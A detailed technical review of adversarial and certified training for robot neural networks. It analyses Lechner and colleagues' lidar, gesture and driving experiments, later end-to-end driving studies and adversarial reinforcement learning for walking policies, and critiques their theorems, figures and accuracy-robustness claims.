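$$\mu' = W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r.$$

In the example, both inputs have centre 0 and half-width 1, so their sum has centre 0 and half-width 2. This half-width is the same sum of absolute weights that gave the worst attack on a linear classifier. An increasing function such as ReLU only has to be evaluated at the two ends of the range.

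The ranges can be much too wide. Suppose two units both compute $\operatorname{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and the output is the difference between them. The true output is always 0, but the method gives a range from −2 to 2 because it bounds each unit separately and ignores that they are always equal. In a deep network, these errors accumulate.

Training can shrink this gap, because weights that give tight ranges lower the certified loss. Gowal and colleagues calculated an upper limit of 68.4% on the error rate of their CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8 using the intervals alone, and 68.0% using a slow, much more exact solver. The method is also fast. On a small network for handwritten digits, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 8.5 for adversarial training with PGD and 1.5 for standard training.

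However, many accurate networks don't have tight ranges, and certified training rules them out. Mao and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2. Clean accuracy was 91.3% with standard training, 88.7% with adversarial training and 67.5% with interval bound propagation. The most accurate of the newer certified methods they tested reached 78.8%.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that researchers had often tuned older methods poorly, and that better settings raised one method's clean accuracy by nearly 6 points at similar certified accuracy. Certified networks are still generally far less accurate on clean data than standard ones, and larger budgets have brought little progress. Kaulen and colleagues also showed that the common practice of tuning on the test images inflates published scores.

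The lidar network should therefore lose accuracy because it has to be safe and its safety has to be provable by a crude method. That requirement has little to do with ordinary adversarial training.

### The four safety levels

Lechner and colleagues trained the lidar network at four levels of strictness. Level 0 is standard training. At the other levels, the network must not choose any of the three forward commands when a scan meets these conditions:

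| Level | Readings of 0.2 m or less | All other readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three neighbouring rays | 0 to 3 m |
| 2 | One ray | 0 to 3 m |
| 3 | One ray | 0 to 4 m |

Each level has 240 domains, one for each position of the short reading within the central part of the scan. Level 2 covers every scan that level 1 covers, and level 3 covers every scan that level 2 covers.

The guarantee does not rule out all collisions. At levels 1 and 2, it applies only if no reading exceeds 3 m. If a box is 10 cm ahead but a single reading elsewhere in a large room is 5 m, the scan falls outside every domain, unless the robot's software caps its readings. An obstacle 25 cm away is also outside the domains. But levels 2 and 3 require the robot to stop driving forward because of a single short reading, even if it comes from a speck of dust.

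The training procedure is meant to run until the worst certified loss over all domains is no higher than a threshold $\delta$. But the loop in the printed algorithm continues while the number of training rounds is below a minimum *and* the certified loss is above $\delta$, so it would stop at the minimum number of rounds even if the network were still unsafe. The condition should use "or". The thesis prints the same loop, although its text describes training until the limit is low enough.

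### The theorem and its assumptions

Theorem 1 in the 2021 paper states that a network trained in this way has an expected loss inside the safety domains no higher than its expected loss outside them:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L\ \Big|\ x\in\bigcup_i D_i\Big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\ \Big|\ x\notin\bigcup_i D_i\Big].$$

Lechner and colleagues present a two-step argument as proof that safety-domain training tends to cause conditional errors. First, training stops only when the worst loss in every domain is at most $\delta$, so the expected loss inside the domains is at most $\delta$. Second, they assume that the loss on new data is at least as high as the training loss, and that the training loss is at least $\delta$, so the expected loss outside the domains is at least $\delta$.

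The conclusion follows almost entirely from the second assumption. The stopping rule puts the inside loss below $\delta$ and the assumption puts the outside loss above it, so the inequality would hold for any network that met both conditions, however it was trained. Lechner and colleagues say the assumption excludes tasks that are trivially easy to fit. It also excludes any network that satisfies the safety rule and fits its training data with a loss below $\delta$, which is the result an engineer would want.

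The theorem also doesn't compare the network with a standard one. Suppose standard training gives an expected loss of 2.0 inside the domains and 0.5 outside, and safety-domain training gives 0.1 and 0.4. The second network satisfies the theorem's inequality, but its loss is lower both inside and outside the domains. To show that safety-domain training causes errors, a theorem would have to show that it leads to a higher loss outside the domains than standard training does.

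The proof also has a gap. The theorem assumes that the total training loss, which includes the safety term, is at least $\delta$, but the proof needs the loss on the training data alone to be at least $\delta$. For example, with $\delta=0.05$, $\lambda=1$, a data loss of 0.02 and an average safety loss of 0.04, the total is 0.06, so the assumption holds. The expected loss on new data could then be 0.04 inside the domains and 0.03 outside, which contradicts the theorem. Applying the assumption to the data loss alone closes the gap.

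It is unclear whether the robot's networks met even this repaired assumption. The paper reports neither $\delta$ nor the final losses. The level 1 network classified 99.7% of its training scans correctly, so its data loss was probably low.

Lechner and colleagues then argue, in their Implication 1, that the added errors tend to occur near the boundaries of the safety domains. The printed inequality contradicts this, because it places every such error at least $K$ away from all points in the domains. The proof has the same mistake. It treats inputs closer than $K$ as independent of the domains, whereas the paper's "locality" assumption makes inputs independent when they are farther apart than $K$.

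Reversing the signs restores the argument, as long as being close to a domain requires being close to only one of its points. If an input is farther than $K$ from every domain, then by locality the domains don't affect its loss. If we also assume that retraining gives nearly the same loss, removing the domains would change nothing. An input on which the network got worse must therefore lie within $K$ of some domain.

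The corrected statement is still weak. The paper gives no value for $K$, so "near" could mean any distance. A network also uses the same weights for all its inputs, so training it on one region can change its output far away. The locality assumption rules this out, and the conclusion then does little more than restate that assumption. The thesis leaves out both Theorem 1 and Implication 1.

### Results for the gesture network

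Lechner and colleagues trained the gesture network at budgets of 0, 1 and 2. They counted how often each version switched the robot on or off without a command. The count leaves out misreadings that had no effect, such as an "enable" when the robot was already on.

| Budget | Accuracy on training images under attack | Clean validation accuracy | Harmful misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 99.7% (no attack) | 98.4% | 2 |
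| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

In the basic scenario, the operator switched the robot on, led it forward and switched it off, then repeated this with backward motion. Other scenarios added a surgical mask, direct sunlight or a start from under a desk. In one, the operator walked around in front of the robot without giving any command. Two more scenarios used artificial light.

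The network adversarially trained with a budget of 1 lost 5.6 percentage points of clean accuracy, or about 11 of roughly 200 validation images, but caused no more harmful misreadings than the standard network. This result doesn't support the paper's title.

With a budget of 2, the network made at least one harmful misreading in every scenario. If it and the standard network had the same error rate and all errors were independent, a split as uneven as 18 to 2 would occur less than one time in a thousand. But one network's errors on similar images aren't independent, and the researchers tested only one trained network per budget, so another training run might have given a different count.

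Judging by the attack column, training at a budget of 2 appears to have failed. About 45% of the gesture images belong to the idle class, so a classifier that labeled every image "idle" would get about 45% right under any attack. The trained network got 32.5%, even on its own training images. It lost 26.5 points of clean accuracy and gained no useful robustness, so we can't use it to estimate how much clean accuracy a robust network would lose.

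The training procedure may be part of the reason. According to the paper, the researchers adjusted only the last few layers of the ResNet50 to avoid overfitting. The earlier layers kept what they had learned from standard training on ImageNet, so they probably passed on features that small pixel changes could distort. The thesis describes a different procedure, in which the researchers trained a new output layer first and then trained all layers in two rounds.

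The thesis also reports a later experiment, in which a ResNet50 with all layers trained at a budget of 2 kept 98.7% accuracy on clean validation images but got only 76.0% of newly collected images right. The large loss of accuracy on the original validation images was therefore avoidable. The loss on new images may have another cause, such as the shortage of training data.

The one-step attack is another weakness, since networks trained on it can remain vulnerable to PGD. This can't be the only reason the network failed, because it didn't withstand even the one-step attack. A stronger attack in testing would probably have lowered the 52.0% and 32.5% further.

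Lechner and colleagues conclude from the spread of misreadings over all the scenarios that adversarial training causes transient errors. The counts at a budget of 2 ranged from one to five per scenario, which is compatible with an even spread. The trials didn't test the formal definition, which would require checking the loss on neighbouring images. If the errors are isolated, a simple filter might remove most of them. If 2% of frames were wrong, independently of one another, a robot that waited for three matching frames would see three wrong ones in a row at most 8 times in a million. The researchers don't report trying such a filter.

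### Results for the lidar network

For the lidar network, a scenario counted as passed only if the robot manoeuvred correctly all the way through.

| Level | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Scenarios passed | Scenarios failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 of 7 | None |
| 1 | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 of 7 | Boxes, narrow hallway |
| 2 | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 of 7 | Boxes, narrow hallway, gate |
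| 3 | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 of 7 | All |

The level 3 network seems to have stopped driving forward, which would satisfy the safety rule but leave the robot unable to follow anyone. The scans are spread evenly over seven commands, four of which are not forward commands. A network that recognised those four perfectly and never chose a forward one would score 4/7, or 57.1%, almost exactly the training accuracy in the table.

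Levels 1 and 2 are more informative. The level 1 network fitted its training scans slightly better than the standard network did and was worse only on new scans, so the safety rule didn't stop it from learning the training data. One possible reason is overfitting, because according to the thesis, the safety-trained networks went through the training data 2,000 times and the standard network only 20 times. The researchers don't report results for a standard network trained for 2,000 rounds, which would have shown how much of the 7.9-point loss came from the longer training.

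The gap between seven and five passes is also small. If two of the fourteen runs by these two networks had failed at random, there would be a 23% chance that both failures were in the level 1 network's runs. The pattern across levels makes chance a less likely explanation, because whenever a network failed a scenario, all the stricter networks failed it too.

Levels 1 and 2 failed only while driving forward, which Lechner and colleagues take as evidence that errors occur near the edges of the safety domains. This is plausible for the lidar data. If all readings are below 3 m and the shortest central one is 0.5 m, changing that one reading by 0.3 m puts the scan inside a level 2 domain. Boxes and hallway walls produce many short readings, so a network trained not to output forward commands inside the domains could easily fail to output them just outside as well.

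Lechner and colleagues later retested both tasks using accuracy thresholds of 90% and 80%, which they drew from these trials. The thresholds are rough because no gesture network scored between 71.9% and 92.8%, and no lidar network between 76.8% and 84.7%. The true limits could lie anywhere in those ranges.

The standard lidar network passed every scenario, but the researchers constructed a scan that made it output "forward" with a large object 10 cm ahead. The networks at levels 1 to 3 provably can't make this mistake on any scan within their domains.

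This protection would do little against someone who controls the lidar data, because the guarantee applies only if the short readings reach the network. An attacker could replace them with longer ones, and a safety-trained network could then drive the robot forward without violating the guarantee. The guarantee is more useful against accidents, where the lidar detects the obstacle correctly but the rest of the scan is unlike anything in the training data.

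### The authors' explanation, and the missing attack trials

In a March 2021 interview for TechTalks' *Adversarial training reduces safety of neural networks in robots*, Lechner described adversarial training as "essentially re-weighting the importance of different parts of the data domain". On this view, a network with limited capacity and data does better on the protected inputs by doing worse on others. The lidar results fit this view: the safety-trained networks became reliable near obstacles but worse at passing through tight spaces. The gesture network at a budget of 2 does not fit it well, since it did badly on both altered and ordinary images.

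Lechner also stressed that a robot's safety depends on where errors occur and how large they are. Mistaking a truck for a car, for example, is usually less dangerous than mistaking it for a pedestrian, but both errors lower accuracy by the same amount. The robot trials capture such differences, which is the study's main advantage over image benchmarks.

Lechner told TechTalks that the researchers never saw the standard network crash the robot, and questioned why anyone would use adversarial training in that case. But nobody attacked the robot during the seven scenarios, so the trials measured the harm that adversarial training does in ordinary operation but not the harm it might prevent.

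A rough calculation shows how much this omission matters. If we favour robust training by assuming that an attack always makes the standard lidar network fail and never affects the level 1 network, the standard network completes a share $1-q$ of its runs, where $q$ is the share under attack, and the level 1 network completes 5/7. Level 1 therefore completes more runs only if $q$ is above 2/7, or about 29%.

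That figure treats all failures as equally bad, but it is much worse for the attacked robot to hit a person than for the level 1 robot to stop in a hallway. Counting a collision as ten times as bad lowers the break-even share to about 3%. Few person-following robots would be attacked even that often, so standard training may still be the better choice for this robot. For a heavier machine that could kill someone in a single collision, the same two failed scenarios might be acceptable.

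## Driving, gesture and lidar tasks retested with better methods, 2023

The 2021 robot trials tested one network at each setting and left out several methods that image researchers were using to reduce the loss of accuracy. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner and colleagues tried five of these methods on robot tasks: larger networks, vision transformers, smooth activation functions, stronger weight decay and adversarial weight perturbation. They trained 456 networks to steer a simulated car, recognise the gestures that switch the person-following robot on and off, or drive that robot by lidar.

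The preprint of April 2022 covers the first four remedies and 435 networks, of which 240 are for lidar, 150 for gesture recognition and 45 for driving. The journal version of March 2023 adds adversarial weight perturbation and 21 more networks. The researchers did not run the physical robot again, so the gesture and lidar results are accuracies on recorded data.

### How the remedies work

The case for larger networks comes from Bubeck and Sellke's law that a network needs many more weights to fit its data smoothly than just to fit it. The enlarged driving network has about 17 times as many weights as the baseline. It also has batch normalisation layers, which the baseline lacks, so a difference between the two may have causes other than size.

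A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to let each patch use information from every other patch. The driving transformer divides its 160-by-48 image into 40 patches. A convolutional network instead slides small filters over the image and at first combines only neighbouring pixels.

Researchers disagree about whether this helps against attacks. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) reports that some studies found transformers harder to fool because they rely less on fine detail, while others found them just as vulnerable. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) found that convolutional networks withstood attacks as well as transformers did once they were trained with the transformers' recipe.

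Smooth activation functions replace ReLU, the usual nonlinear step after each layer, whose slope jumps abruptly from 0 for negative inputs to 1 for positive ones. Adversarial training uses these slopes twice, to compute the attack and to update the weights. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) studied these two uses separately on ImageNet by keeping ReLU in the network and smoothing only the slopes.

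Using a smoother slope for ReLU when computing the attack raised robust accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.5, as a stronger attack would. Using it when updating the weights raised robust accuracy by 2.8 points and clean accuracy by 0.6. Replacing ReLU entirely with the smooth function SiLU, $x/(1+e^{-x})$, raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3% and clean accuracy from 68.8% to 69.7%.

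In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) found that SiLU cut the gap between robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 training and test images from 33 points to 7, but almost entirely by lowering accuracy on the training images. SiLU's best robust accuracy on test images was 49.4%, compared with 51.1% for ReLU.

Weight decay adds to the loss a penalty that grows with the squares of the weights. According to *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022), a penalty that is too small may allow overfitting, and one that is too large can prevent the network from fitting its training data. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a slight change in weight decay could lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 7 points.

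Lechner and colleagues tried one higher weight decay per task, five times the baseline's for driving and a small penalty in place of none for lidar. That tests an increase but doesn't find the best setting. They also used the Adam optimiser for all three tasks. On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues measured 44.0% robust accuracy with Adam and 48.5% with gradient descent with momentum, so a different optimiser might have made the robot networks more robust.

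### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation trains a network against worst-case changes to its weights as well as to its inputs. It is meant to reduce robust overfitting, in which a network learns to withstand attacks on its training images but not on new ones. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that after 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, a small network had 84% robust accuracy on training images and 43% on test images.

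The training objective contains a second maximisation:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $v$ is a change to the weights and $l$ numbers the layers. The limit $\gamma$ is relative, so a layer with large weights may change more than a layer with small ones. One round of training runs as follows:

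1. Compute the altered images, as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. Shift the weights in the direction that most raises the loss on the whole batch, by at most a fraction $\gamma$ of each layer's size. The main CIFAR-10 experiments used 0.5%.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the shifted weights.
4. Undo the shift, and use that gradient to update the original weights.

The resulting network is at a flat minimum, meaning that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. The same weights give somewhat different losses on training images and new images, and a flat minimum can help keep the loss on new images low despite that difference. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that flatter networks tended to keep more of their robustness on new examples, although this correlation doesn't prove that flatness is the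 cause.

On CIFAR-10, weight perturbation raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a large network from 52.6% to 54.0% and lowered its clean accuracy from 86.1% to 85.6%. Combined with TRADES, it raised robust accuracy by 3.1 points and clean accuracy by 0.7. Weight perturbation added about 8% to the training time. Random weight shifts of any size had almost no benefit.

### The driving simulator

The driving networks estimate the curvature of the road ahead from a camera image. Lechner and colleagues trained them on recordings of a human driver on a test track, then let them steer in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from real recordings instead of computer-generated scenery. As Amini, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe in *VISTA 2.0*, the simulator calculates where the steering command takes the virtual car, finds the recorded frame closest to that position, reconstructs the scene in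 3D and renders it from the car's new viewpoint. Amini, Wang and colleagues also trained networks in VISTA that drove a full-size car without further adjustment.

The test therefore runs in closed loop. Lechner and colleagues trained each design with a multi-step attack at budgets from 0 to 8, then tested each network in 400 runs, 100 in each of four conditions. The training data included summer and winter drives different from those used for testing, but no autumn or night drives. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

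In the familiar conditions, the number of crashes in 200 summer and winter runs was:

| Network | Budget 0 (standard) | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 63 |
| Larger network | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 39 |
| Vision transformer | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| SiLU | 3 | 5 | 21 | 67 | 159 |
| More weight decay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 86 |

Adversarial training with a small budget did almost no harm here. At a budget of 8, the baseline crashed in nearly a third of its runs, compared with 4.5% for the transformer. The larger network also did better than the baseline, but more weight decay helped only at small budgets.

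SiLU made driving much worse. One possible reason is that smoother slopes make the training attacks stronger and so reduce ordinary performance, an effect Xie and colleagues isolated. The weight decay may also have been too high, since Pang and colleagues found that several smooth functions needed a tenth of the usual amount, and Lechner and colleagues report no separate tuning for SiLU.

Autumn and night gave a very different picture. These are crashes per 100 runs:

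| Network | Autumn, budget 0 | Autumn, budget 1 | Autumn, budget 8 | Night, budget 0 | Night, budget 1 | Night, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 30 | 85 | 36 | 78 | 87 |
| Larger network | 1 | 14 | 86 | 52 | 90 | 94 |
| Vision transformer | 0 | 43 | 78 | 68 | 69 | 64 |
| SiLU | 1 | 45 | 91 | 71 | 79 | 94 |
| More weight decay | 7 | 32 | 87 | 62 | 60 | 95 |

In autumn, adversarial training with the smallest budget raised the crash rate across all five designs from 2% to 33%. The same networks had crashed in under 1% of their summer and winter runs, so testing only in familiar conditions would have missed nearly all of the harm. None of the four variants prevented the increase. At night, the standard networks already crashed in 58% of runs, so adversarial training had less room to raise the rate.

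The study doesn't explain why autumn was so hard. The networks may have learned to ignore weak visual cues and depend on a few strong ones, such as a sharp road edge, which fallen leaves could hide. Individual crash counts are uncertain because each comes from a single trained network. The transformer's autumn crashes, for example, fell from 91 at a budget of 5 to 69 at a budget of 6. But all five designs got much worse in autumn at every budget, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

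Adding simulated views from off-centre positions to the training data might have reduced the harm. Amini and colleagues found that such views made networks much better at recovering from bad positions. Lechner and colleagues describe training only on the human driver's recordings, which probably contain few such recoveries.

Nobody attacked the simulated cars, so the crash counts measure only the harm adversarial training does to ordinary driving, not its protection against attacks. The assumption most favourable to adversarial training is that an attack always makes the standard transformer crash and never affects the one trained at a budget of 8. Under that assumption, the adversarially trained transformer crashes less often if attackers target more than 4.5% of runs in summer and winter, or more than 78% in autumn.

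### Gesture recognition in a new place

For the gesture task, Lechner and colleagues took networks pretrained on large image collections and fine-tuned all their layers on the 2021 gesture images. They used three convolutional networks (ResNets) and three vision transformers (ViTs) of different sizes, and trained each network five times at each budget.

They also collected 459 new images at another time and place. The original validation images came from the same sessions as the training images, so a network could do well on them without recognising gestures elsewhere. The table gives averages for selected networks. Robust accuracy was measured on the original validation images under attacks with a budget of 8, and clean accuracy was measured on the new images.

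| Network | Training budget | Robust accuracy, validation images | Clean accuracy, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0 (standard) | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet50 | 1 | 18.9% | 86.1% |
| ResNet50 | 4 | 77.0% | 68.6% |
| ViT-Small | 0 (standard) | 0.8% | 94.1% |
| ViT-Small | 2 | 48.0% | 83.3% |
| ViT-Large | 0 (standard) | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| ViT-Large | 2 | 67.1% | 89.6% |
| ViT-Large | 8 | 58.0% | 47.2% |
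| ViT-Large with weight perturbation | 8 | 89.7% | 88.9% |

Training ResNet50 at a budget of 4 lowered its clean accuracy by only 2.7 points on the validation images, from 99.5% to 96.8%, but by 24.9 points on the new ones. As in the autumn drives, most of the loss appeared only when conditions changed.

ResNet50 seems to do better under attack than without one because the two columns come from different images. On the same images, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so this network's robust accuracy in the new place is at most 68.6%. The break-even share of attacked images is therefore at least 27%.

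ViT-Large did better. Adversarial training at a budget of 1 or 2 raised its average clean accuracy on new images about 4 points above the standard version's. The gain is about twice its standard error, so it may be partly due to chance. With weight perturbation, ViT-Large trained at a budget of 8 also beat its standard version by 3.0 points in clean accuracy and had far higher robust accuracy. It was still 5.2 points less accurate on clean images than the standard ViT-Small, which was the best network on those images. Attackers would have to alter at least 6% of the images before this robust ViT-Large made fewer errors than the standard ViT-Small.

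Weight perturbation seems to have done more here than reduce overfitting, and may have raised average accuracy mainly by preventing runs that failed to learn the task. Without it, ViT-Large's validation accuracy at a budget of 8 averaged 64.6%, with a standard deviation of 22.9 points over the five runs, so some of them had evidently failed. The result with weight perturbation probably comes from fewer runs than the others, because 21 additional networks are enough for only four averages of five runs.

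Similar failures make it hard to judge the effect of network size. At a budget of 8, ResNet101, ResNet152 and ViT-Small all had about 44% accuracy on the validation images and 41% to 42% on the new ones. These are almost exactly the shares of "idle" images in the two sets, so the networks had probably learned to predict "idle" for every image. ResNet101 did so even at a budget of 4. Lechner and colleagues concluded that larger convolutional networks were not more robust in practice, but the larger networks may have needed different training settings.

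Lechner and colleagues also changed the accuracy they treat as acceptable. They cite the 2021 trials for a threshold of 90% on validation images, but highlight results above 80% on the new ones. At 80%, all six standard networks pass, as do eight of the 24 combinations of network and budget with ordinary adversarial training. At 90%, only the standard ResNet50 and ViT-Small pass, so no robust network counts as usable. A lower threshold may be reasonable for harder images, but no robot trial supports the 80% figure.

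The robust accuracies may be too high, because the printed formula for the multi-step attack has an error. Each step replaces the previous change instead of adding to it, so after $k$ steps the change would be only $\varepsilon/k$. If the code followed this formula, the attacks were much weaker than their stated budgets.

### Wider lidar networks

The lidar task repeats the certified training of 2021, which proves that the network won't drive forward when a scan meets the conditions of its safety level. Lechner and colleagues widened the network from 360,000 to as many as 5.7 million weights. These are the average validation accuracies over five runs:

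| Safety level | 360,000 weights | 5.7 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 83.2% | 85.2% |
| 1 | 75.1% | 78.7% |
| 3 | 51.8% | 53.9% |

At level 1, the smallest network lost 8.1 points, and the widest recovered 3.6 of them. At level 2, the widest reached 78.5%. No certified network passed the 80% threshold, but that threshold is too rough to establish that 78.7% is too low. As in 2021, the certified networks trained for far longer than the standard ones, which may account for some of the gap.

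SiLU was unsuitable for this task because the certification method needs an activation function that never decreases, and SiLU dips slightly below zero before it rises. The researchers instead used ELU, another smooth function, which lowered accuracy by 10 points or more even with standard training. The ELU networks scored about 53% at every certified level, the same as the strictest networks, so the ELU networks had probably stopped driving forward. More weight decay made no clear difference to standard networks and lowered the accuracy of the wide certified ones.

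### The "order of magnitude" claim

Lechner and colleagues concluded in the preprint's abstract that the side effects of adversarial training "outweigh the improvements by an order of magnitude". They use "improvements" to mean the gains from the remedies, as the introduction makes clear, so they are claiming that adversarial training takes away about ten times as much performance as the remedies restore.

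In the table below, the loss is how much the baseline's performance fell when it switched from standard to adversarial training. The recovered part is how much better a network with the named remedy did at the same training budget or safety level. Both are in percentage points, based on the share of runs without a crash for driving and on accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | Training | Remedy | Loss | Recovered | Ratio |
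|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, summer and winter | Budget 8 | Vision transformer | 31.5 | 27.0 | 1.2 |
| Driving, autumn | Budget 8 | Vision transformer | 84 | 7 | 12 |
| Driving, night | Budget 8 | Vision transformer | 51 | 23 | 2.2 |
| Gestures, new images | Budget 2 | ViT-Large | 17.5 | 13.6 | 1.3 |
| Gestures, new images | Budget 8 | ViT-Large with weight perturbation | 41.7 | 37.1 | 1.1 |
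| Lidar | Level 1 | Widest network | 8.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Lidar | Level 3 | Widest network | 31.4 | 2.1 | 15 |

The ratio reaches ten only for autumn driving and the strictest lidar level. Choosing the remedy after seeing the results makes the remedies look somewhat better than they are, but correcting for this would not raise a ratio of 1.2 to ten. The tenfold claim fit gestures at a budget of 8 before the journal version, when the best remedy recovered only 2.8 points. In the journal version, weight perturbation changed that result, but the wording of the claim stayed the same.

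The claim also changed meaning in the journal abstract, where Lechner and colleagues wrote that the loss of clean accuracy "outweighs the improved robustness by an order of magnitude". This compares the loss with the gain in robustness itself, and the gesture results contradict it. ResNet50 at a budget of 4 lost 24.9 points of clean accuracy and gained 74.7 points of robust accuracy, three times as much. Under attacks of size 8, the loss exceeded the gain in only five of the 24 combinations, and never by more than a quarter. In all five, some or all of the training runs had apparently failed. The driving and lidar tests didn't measure robust accuracy, so they can't support the new wording either.

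The journal abstract is also milder than the preprint, which called for "more substantial advances" before adversarial training could benefit robots. The journal version acknowledges progress and calls for "further advances".

### Driving studies since 2023

In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained two larger driving systems, UniAD and VAD, and tested them under attack. Each system detects other road users, predicts their movements and plans a path within one network. The training method alters both the camera images and the signals passed between the network's parts, choosing all of these changes to raise the combined loss. It also adjusts the weight of each part's loss as training proceeds.

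The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the recorded one over the next three seconds. This is an error, so lower is better.

| System | Training | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Standard | 1.08 | 2.55 |
| UniAD | Ordinary adversarial | 1.46 | 2.31 |
| UniAD | Module-wise | 1.28 | 1.78 |
| VAD | Standard | 0.73 | 1.35 |
| VAD | Ordinary adversarial | 1.26 | 1.42 |
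| VAD | Module-wise | 1.08 | 1.24 |

For UniAD, the module-wise method lowers average error if attackers alter more than about 21% of the images, while ordinary adversarial training does so only above 61%. For VAD, ordinary adversarial training made planning worse with and without an attack, and the module-wise method lowers average error only above 76%. These thresholds apply only to this attack. Zhang and colleagues set its budget at 0.2 without giving the pixel scale, so we can't compare it with the budgets in the other studies.

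The module-wise version of VAD has a planning error of 1.08 metres without an attack, but 0.89 under PGD and 0.72 to 0.73 under two attacks computed on other networks. An attack should not make planning more accurate, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong. According to the text, the method reduces VAD's planning error by 0.58 metres, but the table of direct attacks shows a reduction of at most 0.11.

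Zhang and colleagues then tested both systems in closed loop in CARLA, adding one fixed noise pattern to every camera image. The attack lowered the driving score of standard UniAD from 39.4 to 37.9, and the hardened version scored 38.9 under attack. Standard VAD fell from 37.7 to 25.6. The hardened VAD scored 35.4 according to the paper's table, which would recover most of the loss, but 26.9 according to its text, which would recover about a tenth. The researchers give no closed-loop score for the hardened systems without an attack, so these tests don't show how much hardening reduced ordinary driving performance.

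On images with snow, frost, noise and other corruptions, the module-wise method reduced the planning error by 0.15 metres on average, which seems to conflict with the autumn crashes. But this test used recorded drives instead of a closed loop and didn't include a new season, so both results may be right.

More recent closed-loop studies have tested driving systems under attack, but have not tested adversarial training as a defence. *AD²* (2026) compares two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, with and without attacks on their cameras. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), UniAD and VAD scored above 0.8 in ordinary simulated traffic and did much worse when other vehicles drove adversarially.

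## Walking and balancing policies trained by reinforcement learning

Steering and gesture networks learn from recordings that come with correct answers. Walking robots usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which nobody supplies the right answer. At each step the policy receives an observation, such as joint angles and the tilt of the body, and outputs an action, such as a set of motor commands. A simulator computes what happens next and returns a reward, for example a number that rises with forward speed and falls with energy use. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The aim is to maximise the expected total

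$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

An adversary can interfere with this loop in several places. It can alter the observation, so that the policy reacts to a state the robot isn't in, or push the robot, which changes the state itself. It can also change the action on its way to the motors, either by occasionally replacing it with a harmful one or by blending the two. Most research concerns altered observations, and *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes attacks on actions as less explored.

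### An opponent that pushes the robot

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known early method. It builds on an idea from H-infinity control, that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. If a real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for instance, there is additional drag on the robot's feet. A policy that withstands well-chosen pushes should therefore cope with such differences too.

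A second network, the opponent, applies forces to chosen parts of the simulated body, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. Training alternates between improving the policy against a fixed opponent and improving the opponent against a fixed policy. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. The table gives the reward of the best policy for each task when nothing disturbs it. Reward scales differ between tasks, so rewards are comparable only within a row.

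| Task | Standard training | Training against an opponent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 5,093 | 5,444 | +7% |
| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | 5,418 | 5,854 | +8% |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 | −1% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,614 | 3,590 | −1% |

The average reward over all 50 policies was higher with an opponent in training in all four locomotion tasks. Pinto and colleagues then trained a new opponent against each finished policy, and the policies originally trained with an opponent kept more of their reward. They also did better under most combinations of changed mass and friction. These results appear only as graphs, so we can't calculate a break-even share of disturbed runs.

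Training with an opponent led to higher undisturbed rewards, even though standard training maximises this same reward in the same simulator. Standard training evidently didn't find the best policy, since no other method could have beaten it if it had. The opponent seems to have helped the search by forcing the robot into situations it would otherwise have rarely visited. By contrast, the robust controller in Lee and colleagues' cart-and-pole test did better because the engineer's model was wrong.

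Other papers report the same effect. *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports better results from its method both with and without disturbances, and also runs the method on a physical pendulum. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) reports higher reward without disturbances after training against a group of adversaries.

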